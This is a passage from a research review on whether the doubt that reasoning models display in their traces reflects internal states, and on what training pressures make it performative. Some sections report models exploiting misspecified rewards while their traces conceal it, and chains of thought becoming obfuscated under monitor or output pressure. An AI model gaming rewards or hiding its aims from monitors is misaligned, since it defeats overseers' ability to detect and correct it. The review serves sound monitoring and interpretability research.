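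Individual doubts may still reflect real checks despite these mixed results. When a model checks an answer and confirms it, the probe's prediction should not change, so a real check would look like a failure in this test. The probe also averages over the whole trace so far, which may delay or smooth out its response to a new step. To distinguish real checks from routine ones, researchers would need cases where they know there was an error to find, such as traces with planted errors.

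### A step-by-step measure of commitment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, tried to measure the mismatch at every step. They tested nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems. Their method needs no trained probe. It uses the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and converts them into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. If the correct answer's token gets a probability above 0.3, the model counts as committed to it. The text counts as having arrived once the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. Alignment is then

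alignment = steps where the two agree / all steps

Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the lens detects the answer from step 3 onwards, but the answer first appears in the text in step 8. The two disagree in steps 3 to 7, so alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all models and problem sets. The researchers classified 58.0% of the mismatches they detected as "confabulated" steps, which they describe as reasoning that continues after the model has committed to its answer.

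The score doesn't distinguish early commitment from the reverse, where the answer appears in the text before the lens detects it. If a trace lists all the options in step 1, including the correct one, and the lens detects the answer only in step 6, the text counts as having reached the answer in step 1. The two then disagree in steps 1 to 5, and alignment is again 50%. Some of the results look like artifacts of the scoring. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, alignment was 89.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 89.7% for the 32-billion one. It is hard to see how a change in reasoning with model size would produce that drop and recovery.

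The label "confabulated" has a similar problem. A step gets it if lens and text disagree and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02. The criterion doesn't require that probability to be high, so it can also apply to steps where the model has not committed to an answer. About 85% of steps with this label come from traces in which the lens did not lead the text by two steps or more, so most of them can't belong to a long stretch of writing between the model reaching an answer internally and stating it. In those traces, the text may have mentioned the answer first, or never mentioned it in a form the automatic check recognised.

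Li and colleagues ran several checks, which vary in strength.

- They looked at 1,704 of the confabulated steps and found that the committed answer never changed during them. But the criterion had already selected steps where the probability barely moved, so a check that changed the answer could hardly have been among them.
- Two other ways of reading the activations gave supporting results. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of classifications. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt so that the model itself decodes it, agreed on about 75% of steps, and nearly all the disagreements were cases where only Patchscopes detected the answer. The logit lens thus rarely gives false positives by this standard, but it may register many answers late.
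- They removed the direction in the activations that corresponds to the answer's token and let the model answer again. This switched answers between right and wrong in up to 55% of cases, though that figure is 11 out of 20 and reflects the most effective of several strengths. In some runs the output collapsed into repeated fragments of a word. The test shows that the model needs this direction in order to write the answer, which is less than showing that it had decided on it.

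The last check also casts doubt on the results for ProsQA, a planning task full of made-up words, where alignment fell as low as 4.4%. In one run the altered model wrote "impu" for "impus" and "wumpu" for "wumpus". The direction apparently represented a word ending that several of these words share, so a high reading for it does not necessarily indicate one particular answer. The paper reports that alignment tends to be lowest where written reasoning helps most, with a correlation of −0.42, but this pattern depends on ProsQA. Without that task, the correlation is +0.09.

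The study's results still agree with those of Boppana and colleagues, and with the forced-answering results of Scalena and colleagues, that information about an answer is often available before the answer appears in the text. The 61.9% figure does not measure the share of honest steps. It also provides little evidence about displayed doubt, because the method doesn't separate steps with reflection markers from the rest. Once the answer has appeared in both the text and the lens output, all later steps count as aligned, including many rechecks.

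### Activity that precedes a "wait"

Other researchers have looked for what in the activations makes a model write "wait" at all. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They ran both on the same traces by the reasoning model, in which GPT-4o had marked the backtracking. For each model they computed

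direction = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

The most effective direction came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. When the researchers added this direction to the reasoning model's activations, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction from the base model worked about as well as the reasoning model's own, and the two were similar (a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Adding either direction to the base model's activations did not make it backtrack.

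So the base model already represented something that tends to precede backtracking, and fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response. This matches the training histories, in which many base models could reflect but seldom wrote "wait" unprompted.

The direction could represent something like uncertainty, or only that a line of thought has ended. It doesn't simply represent the word "wait" or "but", because adding it at that layer did not directly raise the scores of those words. The difference matters for monitoring because the "wait" that follows would be a sign of trouble only if the direction represents uncertainty.

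The direction failed as a detector of backtracking. It was active through much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. A cause can be a poor detector if it is one of several. Suppose a model backtracks whenever three signals add up to more than 10. With signals of 4, 3 and 1, it doesn't backtrack, but adding 5 to the first makes it do so. With signals of 1, 6 and 5, it backtracks although the first is low. An experimenter could trigger backtracking at will by raising the first signal and still predict it badly from that signal alone. Ward and colleagues suspect a similar arrangement, because adding the direction triggered backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones.

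They also noticed that random noise in the activations made the model write "Wait" more often, though the text remained coherent. They mention this only as an informal observation, but it suggests that a "wait" can follow a disturbance unrelated to the problem.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same pair of models with a crosscoder. This tool breaks the activations of both models down into a common list of features, here 32,768 of them, each meant to capture one recurring pattern. For the moment just before a "wait", they estimated each feature's contribution as

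contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

They then examined the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. The promoters were mostly active during backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "But". Some suppressors were active at the end of the reasoning or on a final answer, and others were active when the model started over. Whether "wait" appears thus depends on signals to wrap up as well as signals to reconsider. Stronger signals to wrap up could remove the visible doubts from a trace without changing how well the model detects errors.

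The researchers also amplified individual features while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Before the intervention, it correctly reasoned that one of the primes had to be 2. With one feature amplified, it repeatedly wrote that it didn't know how many primes there were or which ones it needed. The problem hadn't changed, so the doubt in the text came from the amplification. Amplifying many of the promoters made the model produce only strings of "wait", and the researchers' best guess is that these features contribute to the word itself and not to any kind of reasoning.

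Amplifying a feature did not improve the model's answers. The model had solved 81 of 100 MATH-500 problems before the researchers amplified one of four features for the first 100 tokens. The traces became 21% to 45% longer at the median. The model solved 84, 81 and 79 problems with the three suppressor features, which is no change on such a small sample, and 61 with the fourth feature, which promotes "wait".

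Both studies chose which moments to examine based on what the model wrote next. Neither compared the same signals before correct and incorrect steps, so they identify causes of the words but don't show that those causes are related to mistakes.

### When a wrong first guess causes the doubt

Doubt in the text can also have a real internal cause and still be misleading. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads the question, and reflects more when its later reasoning contradicts that guess. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's guesses for an AIME problem were around 20. Its reasoning reached the correct answer, 211, but it kept reflecting long afterwards.

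To estimate the guess, the researchers had each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning, using varied prompts. They then compared these direct answers with the answer the model reached by reasoning, using the average difference for numbers and the share that disagreed for multiple-choice questions. They tested R1, QwQ-32B and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model on letter counting, logic and AIME 2024. Traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with more disagreement than for the other half. Finer breakdowns for two of the models showed that reflection markers also became more common as disagreement increased.

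Harder questions would produce both bad guesses and long traces. The researchers answer that the first complete attempt at a solution was about equally long whatever the disagreement, and that the extra length came afterwards. This partly addresses the objection, but two questions can take equally long to solve and still differ in how sure the model is of the result. The measure has another weakness on AIME, where the models' direct answers were almost never right, so a large numerical difference may just mean that the correct answer was a large number.

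An intervention gives better evidence. When the distilled model first reached an answer, the researchers deleted the question from its context and let it continue.

| Problem set | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question deleted | Reduction in text after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (English) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting (Chinese) | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
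| KnowLogic (logic) | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

With the question deleted, the model wrote a third to a half less after its first answer and did about as well. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that rereading the question revives the first guess. But without the question, the model also has nothing to check its work against, and that alone could shorten the reflection. In a second experiment, they trained guesses into the model. It reflected more when the guesses were wrong and less when they were accurate, which supports their explanation more directly.

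The value of these doubts to a monitor depends on which side of the conflict tends to be right. In the Chinese letter-counting task, R1 was right 99.2% of the time after reasoning, while its most common direct answer was right 55.8% of the time. The two answers therefore disagreed on at least 43% of the questions, and the reasoned answer was correct in at least 98% of those cases. If such conflicts prompt R1 to write "wait", nearly all the doubts they cause in this task will be about correct answers. Even if a probe confirmed that each doubt corresponds to a real conflict, the doubts would be almost useless as warnings of error.

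### Why a decodable answer may not be settled

A probe can accurately predict a model's answer from its activations even when further reasoning could still change that answer. An answer can therefore be decodable before the model has "made up its mind", although descriptions of performative reasoning often move from the first claim to the second.

In R1's trace on a Python question, for example, the probe initially predicted an option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Boppana and colleagues correctly present the case as genuine reasoning, but someone who stopped reading when the probe reached 90% would have called the rest of the trace performative.

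When a perfectly calibrated probe is 95% confident of the model's final answer, the model will still end up with a different answer about once in 20 times. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning at that level of confidence on MMLU-Redux, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text was unnecessary, but some of the lost accuracy probably came from answers that the model would still have corrected. The researchers point out that a model optimized only for expected accuracy may do well to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

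The logit lens gives similar examples. In one trace, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 through 15 steps of a physics problem. Its written calculation came to 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58, and it wrote that the result matched none of the choices, so the doubt in the text was justified. The lens shows that the letter of the correct option was easy to predict, but it is unclear in what sense the model had settled on an answer that its own calculation contradicted. The lens can also lag behind the text. On a problem whose answer was 16, it read 0.00 while the model wrote the inequality that gives 16, then 1.00 one step later, when the model stated the result.

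The same researchers appended "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished reasoning and had the models recheck it. On one logic task where they described the model as already strongly committed, Llama's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Each task had 40 questions, so this was a net loss of nine correct answers, which means at least nine supposedly settled answers changed.

A probe may also identify an answer that the model hasn't reached. The activations may contain separate clues for each option, and a trained probe can learn to combine them before the model does. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random answers, which then predicted no better than chance. But even a probe that combined clues by itself would fail to predict random answers to new questions, so this control doesn't rule it out. Forced answering is more convincing because the model itself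 has to produce the answer. The case for calling a doubt performative would be strongest if the probe predicted an answer with high confidence, forced answering gave the same answer, and editing the remaining text didn't change it.

It is harder to say what the probe should predict for misbehaviour, because an agent in doubt about its permissions is not choosing among four options. None of these studies built and tested a comparable probe. To do so, developers would need many runs in which the agent went ahead and many in which it held back, and would then have to test whether the probe still worked on situations unlike those in its training.

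### Revision without words

A model can also change course without showing doubt in the text, as in the silent bypasses that Jia and Mu found after planting errors. Li and colleagues looked for the same thing in unedited traces and classified 5.2% of the mismatches they detected as "silent error correction". In their example, the lens and the text of Qwen2.5-14B differ for three steps of a logic problem and then match again, with no comment in between.

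That figure probably includes many cases where nothing was corrected. The detector looks for a run of disagreement that ends without an explicit revision, but the same pattern appears whenever the model has the right answer internally for a few steps before writing it down. In a separate audit, silent correction and early commitment overlapped more often than any other pair of categories. To identify a real silent correction, researchers would have to show that the model first leaned towards a wrong answer and then abandoned it. A probe that gives a probability for each option could show this, but a measure that tracks only the correct answer can't.

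Text may become an even less reliable guide to a model's doubt if models do more of their reasoning outside it. *Training large language models to reason in a continuous latent space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) explores this approach, using vectors as the intermediate steps. A model that reasons this way could abandon one line of reasoning for another without producing a reflection marker. A monitor that searches for "wait" would have no reasoning text to search, and overseers would have to rely on tools like the ones described in this section, despite their limits.

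## Training pressure: what could turn reflection into a show

Whether a model's doubt is for show depends on what its training favoured, which can't be read directly from its traces or activations. Four kinds of training could make the doubt a model shows differ from its real doubt: rewarding correct outcomes, fine-tuning on existing traces, rewarding reflection itself, and rewarding traces that score well with a monitor or judge. Most of the experiments cover mathematics and creative writing, but one study trained models to go against their instructions.

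### Outcome rewards and the words that come with them

An outcome-based reward credits a successful attempt as a whole, so it can reinforce words that had no effect on the outcome. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right four times. Under GRPO, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three right attempts and one wrong attempt contain "wait", the advantages of those four attempts add up to +2, and training makes "wait" more probable whether or not it helped. Over many problems, chance coincidences should roughly cancel out. A steady association would not cancel out. One could arise if the model wrote "wait" mainly in longer attempts and longer attempts more often reached an answer.

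Outcome rewards have no fixed effect on how often a model displays doubt. They multiplied OLMo-3's use of "wait", a habit it already had from earlier training, but eliminated the word from a small Qwen2.5 model that researchers had taught to use it. *REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no change in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters after further training on a reward for accuracy alone. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average distance between reflection markers fell from 98 tokens to 95.

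A more serious problem arises when the outcome reward doesn't match the task. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately created this mismatch with three open-weight models and three tasks.

- The prompt asked for a response within a word limit, but the model earned a reward only if it exceeded the limit.
- The prompt asked the model to score two responses that human raters had liked equally, but the model earned most by favouring the one from a Gemini model over the one from a Claude model.
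- The prompt asked for working code, but the model earned a reward only if its code passed some of the tests and failed others.

The researchers also trained a second copy of each model on the correct reward. In neither case did the reward depend on the trace.

On average, models trained on the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of their outputs, while models trained on the correct reward produced such outputs 5% of the time. A language model monitor then read the task and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing some other goal. It flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. On the word-limit task, outputs could run to three times the limit while the traces were mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

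One of the study's scores multiplies the share of traces that the monitor flags in the models with the faulty reward by the share that it leaves unflagged in the others. The average was 0.17. A monitor that flagged half of all traces at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flagged none would score 0. The low score therefore mostly means that the traces contained nothing for the monitor to flag. Replacing an older, weaker monitor with a newer one raised the score by only 0.12, and didn't improve it on the judging task, where traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Leaving the word limit out of the prompt didn't make the traces more revealing on average, so the problem doesn't require an open contradiction between instructions and reward.

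Yan and Hewitt did not count reflection markers. But if a trace can contain discussion of a word limit that the output then exceeds, it can presumably also contain a "let me check the length" that has no effect on the length. Such a check would look like a show although training never rewarded the model for looking careful. The result is less alarming when a monitor can see the output, since counting words would expose the overlong responses, but the biased scores would be harder to spot.

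### Imitation of form and function

Fine-tuning on traces trains a model to predict each next word of a written example. If the example contains "Wait, let me check that", the model learns to write this in similar places, whether or not the check in the example mattered. Hwang and colleagues found that s1.1 wrote "wait" often, but to less effect than a model trained on far more traces. This suggests that the wording of reflection is easier to copy than its function.

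Whether training turns reflection into a show depends largely on how developers choose the traces. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 traces to prepare models for open-ended tasks, mainly creative writing. Whenever the generating model wrote a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think", the program sampled several continuations and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one least surprising to the model. A real change of mind is often more surprising than a reassurance, so this rule could favour a "wait" that leads nowhere new, though that is a guess based on the rule alone. In the paper's tests, leaving out the reflection phrases lowered the fine-tuned model's scores on four writing measures by 1.4 to 4.9 points. The traces that contained them therefore seem to have taught the model something useful, at least as judged by the language models that graded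 the writing.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, selected training examples by their results instead. They had models critique their own solutions to mathematics problems, and kept a critique only if it ended with the right answer. A critique that approves a solution without checking it passes this filter only if the solution was already right. The best mix in their tests had 1,000 critiques that fixed a wrong solution and 500 that confirmed a right one, though training on other mixes lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

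They then tested whether the model had learned to criticise or only to sound critical. A distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters reviewed another model's 30 answers to AIME 2024, 7 of them right and 23 wrong. The table gives the reported percentages as numbers of problems.

| Reviewing model | Wrong answers fixed (of 23) | Right answers spoiled (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 1 | 2 |
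| After fine-tuning on selected critiques | 4 | 1 |
| After further training with reflection rewards | 9 | 1 |

The untrained reviewer fixed only one of the 23, though it must have been able to solve roughly ten of them, since it solved 55.6% of the AIME 2024 problems when it worked on them directly. A lack of mathematical ability therefore doesn't fully explain its failure. Imitation can evidently teach a model some ability to correct errors, as well as the appearance of doing so, if the examples contain successful corrections. However, the numbers are tiny, and the model was asked for a critique, which is different from writing "wait" unprompted.

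Yan and Hewitt used a form of imitation to make traces more revealing. After a first training run, a language model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and wrote eight guesses about what the reward favoured. The researchers kept the guess that, when added to the prompt, most increased an untrained model's reward. In a second run, the model being trained could see this guess during half of its attempts, and training reinforced the successful attempts as if the guess had not been there. The model thus learned to state the real aim unprompted, in sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor flagged 85% of exploiting outputs, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, most of all on the judging task.

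Sentences learned this way could have no effect on the output. The researchers partly tested this by giving the traces to the original model, which had never learned to exploit the reward, and having it write the output. On the coding task, it produced exploiting code 28 percentage points more often after the new traces than after the old ones, so the traces did affect what that model wrote. On the word-limit task, both kinds of trace led to overlong outputs about equally often, because the old ones listed many topics to cover. The test doesn't show whether the trained model itself relied on the sentences.

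### Paying for reflection

Some developers reward reflection because other rewards can eliminate it. Deng and colleagues first tried a common length reward that scores shorter responses higher. The table shows how it affected their distilled R1 model on easy problems (GSM8K) and hard ones (AIME 2024). "Spacing" is the average number of tokens between reflection markers, so a higher number means less frequent markers.

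| Rewards in training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K spacing | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.7% | 105 | 48.3% | 85 |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 98 | 50.4% | 82 |
| Accuracy and length | 86.0% | 814 | 50.0% | 99 |
| Accuracy, revised length and reflection | 92.7% | 142 | 54.6% | 86 |

With the length reward, the average number of reflection markers per GSM8K response fell from about 13 to 0.5, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The model kept most of its markers on AIME problems, perhaps because it needed the reflection to get those right. As with the chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues trained, a lack of displayed doubt did not indicate that the model was reliable.

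The reflection reward in the last row counts four words: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". For a response with density D, meaning the number of these words divided by the number of tokens, it is

reflection reward = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

D₀.₂ is the density of reflection words below which the lowest fifth of responses in the training data fall. The reward is zero above this threshold and falls towards −1 below it as the words disappear. Reflection words close together count once, so "wait, wait, wait" counts the same as a single "wait". Deng and colleagues add this to a reward of 1 for a right answer and a revised length reward. The length reward ranges from 1 for the shortest response in the group to 0 for the longest, and is zero for wrong answers.

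The formula doesn't require the markers to contribute to the reasoning. Suppose the threshold is one marker per 200 tokens, and responses in a group range from 300 to 1,300 tokens. A model solves a problem correctly in 400 tokens with one marker. It could then add either an empty 5-token "Wait, that's right." or a real 60-token check that also contains one marker.

| Invented response | Tokens | Markers | Accuracy reward | Length reward | Reflection reward | Total |
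|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | −0.500 | 1.400 |
| With an empty "wait" | 405 | 2 | 1 | 0.895 | −0.012 | 1.883 |
| With a real check | 460 | 2 | 1 | 0.840 | −0.130 | 1.710 |

The empty "wait" earns more reward than the real check because it uses fewer tokens. A real check can make up for this only by correcting mistakes. If the solution would otherwise be right 90% of the time, the empty "wait" earns 0.9 × 1.895 − 0.012 = 1.693 on average, and the real check would have to raise accuracy to 99% to match that.

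However, the incentive is limited, because a third marker would lift the response above the threshold and any more would only add length. This may be why the trained model didn't pad its traces, since its markers remained somewhat rarer than in the starting model. Spacing measures only how often the words occur, not whether the remaining reflections were useful. The higher accuracy in the last row suggests they did no harm, but it can't all be attributed to the reflection reward, because the length reward changed as well.

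### Can a reward pay only for useful reflection?

Wang and colleagues tried to reward the quality of reflection in RLERR, the reinforcement learning stage that follows their fine-tuning. A strong language model such as GPT-4o scores each trace from 0 to 10 using five principles: a reflection should be truthful about the earlier step, propose a way forward, locate the error precisely, verify it rigorously, and add something new. A "fake reflection", which calls a correct step wrong or confirms a wrong one, can score at most 2. Writing "Let me check" and repeating the same wrong logic scores 3 to 5, and finding and fixing an error scores 6 to 8. Insights such as verifying an answer by a different method get the top scores.

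The empty "Wait, that's right." isn't fake under this rubric if the step was right. A careful judge should still give it a low score because it verifies nothing, so RLERR probably removes much of the incentive to add bare markers. But it may create an incentive to stage corrections. A model that makes a small slip, writes "wait" and repairs it meets the description for 6 to 8 points and still reaches the right answer, whereas a model that makes no mistakes has nothing to fix. This follows from the wording of the rubric, but nobody has shown that it happens. Wang and colleagues mention a related risk, that the model becomes overly cautious and tries to correct valid steps.

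Their main measure of success can't detect either problem. The effective reflection ratio (ERR) is the share of all reflection markers that appear in responses with a right answer. Adding ten empty "waits" to a right answer would raise it. But together with accuracy, *a*, it does allow a calculation that matters to a monitor:

markers per wrong answer / markers per right answer = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − ERR) / ERR]

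Before any of the training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 55.6% and an ERR of 0.26 on AIME 2024. The average wrong answer therefore contained (0.556 / 0.444) × (0.74 / 0.26) = 3.6 times as many markers as the average right one. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

| Problem set | Ratio before training | Ratio after RLERR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
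| AIME 2025 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| MATH-500 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.0 | 1.3 |

On the three mathematics sets, the contrast fell by about half. Wang and colleagues treat the higher ERR as evidence of more effective reflection, and the reviewing test partly supports this. But for a monitor that counts markers, the same change makes a high count a weaker warning. The calculation doesn't show whether right answers gained markers or wrong answers lost them.

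OPERA avoids a judge by checking whether reflection makes a good answer more likely. For each prompt, the researchers have a reference response, such as a well-written story. After every step of the trace, they compute how probable the model finds that response. A step counts as productive if it contains a reflection phrase and the probability has gone up. With *n* productive steps, the reward is

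self-reflection reward = tanh(n / τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward levels off. If τ is 2, two productive steps earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96, so adding more soon brings little. OPERA uses this reward only for open-ended tasks. For mathematics it rewards the right answer and nothing else.

A "wait" that doesn't raise the probability of the reference response gets no reward. This improves on counting words, but a model could still collect the reward without reflecting. It could put "Wait," in front of a step that it was going to write anyway, and the step would count if it made the reference response more probable. A tiny accidental rise counts as much as a large one, and decreases aren't penalized. Suppose the logarithm of the probability starts at −100 and goes to −104, −101, −105 and −102 over four steps with reflection phrases. The second and fourth steps count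 as productive, although the reference response has become less probable overall. Jiang and colleagues ignore the size of each change to stop models from exploiting local fluctuations, but the rule seems just as likely to reward those fluctuations.

A second reward in OPERA guards against some of this. It ranks each trace and response against others for the same prompt by how probable they make the reference response, so a trace that goes off topic should rank low. When the researchers removed this reward, Qwen3-8B scored lower on all four writing measures, and on two it scored lower than before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the process may encourage "superficial overthinking". The lower scores are consistent with that, but they measure the final text, not the reflections.

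The results for RLERR are similar. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding only outcomes or only reflection left accuracy on AIME 2024 at around 42% to 44%, while rewarding both produced a peak near 49%. But the final model's reported accuracy was 44.2%, so the advantage may be smaller than the peak suggests.

A brief search found no experiment that rewards displayed doubt and then measures whether the added doubts are empty. Deng and colleagues show that rewarding certain words can preserve them, and Jiang and colleagues show that rewarding reflection can make writing worse if the result isn't rewarded too. That such rewards produce empty doubt is an inference from the incentives. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, only one with a reflection reward, and then planting errors as Kou and colleagues did. If the rewarded model learned only to display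 doubt, it would write "wait" more often after both faulty and clean steps, and d' would not improve.

### When a monitor's verdict becomes the reward

A monitor's score for a trace can also become part of the reward. The model can then raise its reward by behaving better, or by writing traces that score higher while behaving as before. A monitor that penalizes expressions of doubt such as "wait" might teach the model to make the same mistakes without the word, while one that rewards careful-looking work might teach it to write "wait" everywhere. In both cases the word would become less useful as evidence.

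*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the founding experiment on this kind of pressure. According to Yan and Hewitt, it and several later studies found that training against a monitor can make traces less revealing of misbehaviour. This matters more for oversight than padded mathematics does, because the monitor loses evidence of the behaviour it was supposed to catch. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after it accidentally graded the traces of some models, but it still expects one under enough pressure.

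The harm may depend on whether the reward for the trace conflicts with the reward for the output. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) examine this question in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, which Yan and Hewitt cite for the finding that traces can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict. If the same holds for displayed doubt, rewarding the word "wait" is more likely to cause padding than concealment, since writing it barely affects accuracy. Penalizing displayed doubt would be riskier, because the model could satisfy both rewards by correcting a number without writing "wait". Neither prediction has direct experimental support.

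Developers can also use a monitor to reward openness. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the prompts contain interventions meant to steer the model being trained towards a particular outcome. A language model checks whether the final answer matches that outcome, without seeing the trace. In a separate call, a language model reads the trace without the answer and checks whether the trace cites the intervention as a reason and commits to the outcome. The reward depends on both judgements and encourages the model being trained to disclose what influenced it.

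This openness could also become a show. Suppose a prompt hints at option B, but the model would have chosen B anyway. A trace containing the statement "I am choosing B because of the hint" would pass both checks, although the hint made no difference. The researchers would have to compare the model's answers with and without the hint to find out whether the statement is true. A reward for admitting doubt has the same problem, because a judge can't tell from the text alone whether the model was unsure.

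Training can change a trace even when nobody scores it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) is about training in which only the output affects the reward, a setup that Korbak and colleagues had also considered risky. Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* that this obfuscation can extend to tasks outside the training. Hesitant wording might spread or disappear in the same way. If users prefer confident answers, for example, training could remove "I'm not sure" from the answers and, as a side effect, "wait" from the traces. In the models that Yan and Hewitt trained, by contrast, the outputs changed while many of the traces still discussed the original task. Keeping the trace out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't ensure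 that the trace will remain a good guide to the output.

### How well models control what they write

So far, models mostly can't choose freely what to write in their traces, which makes it harder to suspect them of staging their doubts. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gave models problems along with instructions about the trace, such as reasoning about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its trace only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final output. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and harder problems. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, describes this limited control as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

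The figures don't measure how easily a model could add a "wait" when it has no doubt. Avoiding a word that the subject calls for is probably harder than inserting one that fits almost anywhere. Past training may also matter. In a comment under Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' post about the study, someone who appears to be one of them notes that newer Claude models have less control than earlier ones and offers two hypotheses: the newer models may have had more reinforcement learning, and earlier ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had training that put pressure on their traces.

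A model with little control over its reasoning trace is less likely to deliberately fake a doubt in the middle of a difficult problem. This lack of control protects much less against doubts that training has made habitual, because training can change how often a model writes "wait" even if the model can't do so when instructed.

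## Tests of overseers: how well they read reflection, and how to weigh it

An overseer usually has only the text, and two expressions of doubt can read almost alike but have very different effects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trace on a competition geometry problem. At one point the model writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Later it writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The first passage did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, which was correct. The second, in which the model found a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

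The overseer tests below cover mathematics, factual questions and restaurant recommendations. None measures how well an overseer reads expressions of doubt in the reasoning trace of a model that is breaking a rule.

### What a single step changes

Du and colleagues call the change in probability the step's advantage. (In GRPO, the same word refers to the score of a whole attempt.) For a step *a* that follows the text *s*,

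advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the share of continuations from *s* that reach the trace's final answer, and Q(s, a) is the share that do so when the model continues from just after the step. The researchers estimated each share from 50 sampled continuations. For the doubt about point A, the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Because the model goes on writing after the step, the advantage of a bare "let me check" can include the effect of the recalculation it leads to. The True-Thinking Score can't include that effect, because it forces an answer right after the step.

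A useful step can still have a low advantage, because V(s) averages over everything the model might have written next, including the step itself. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 94% of the time if it writes a certain doubt and 52% of the time if it doesn't. If it would write this doubt in 90% of continuations, then V(s) = 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.898, and the advantage is only 0.042. In general, the advantage is the difference the step makes multiplied by the chance that the model would have written something else. Reliable, habitual checks therefore score low. A check of correct work also scores zero if the model would have reached the same answer without it, even if the check would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

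The estimates are also noisy. With 50 continuations on each side of a step, a change smaller than about 28 percentage points can easily go unnoticed, and reliably detecting a 10-point change takes about 392 on each side. Du and colleagues reduced the noise by looking for lasting shifts, which let them pool continuations from many neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% chance that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points. When they selected steps using half of the continuations and checked them against the other half, 97% to 99% held up, compared with only 10% to 36% of the steps selected by a simple before-and-after comparison.

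Only about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off were consequential, and about 0.5% with it on. A language model sorted the steps by type. In correct responses with reasoning on, steps that voiced doubt, reconsidered or backtracked were the most likely to be consequential on both AIME sets, while calculation steps were the most likely on the easier GSM8K problems. With reasoning off, doubts and self-checks were less frequent but again the most likely to be consequential in correct responses. Most doubts could still have changed nothing. If a tenth of the steps in reasoning mode expressed doubt, at most 5% of those doubts could be consequential, even if every consequential step was a doubt.

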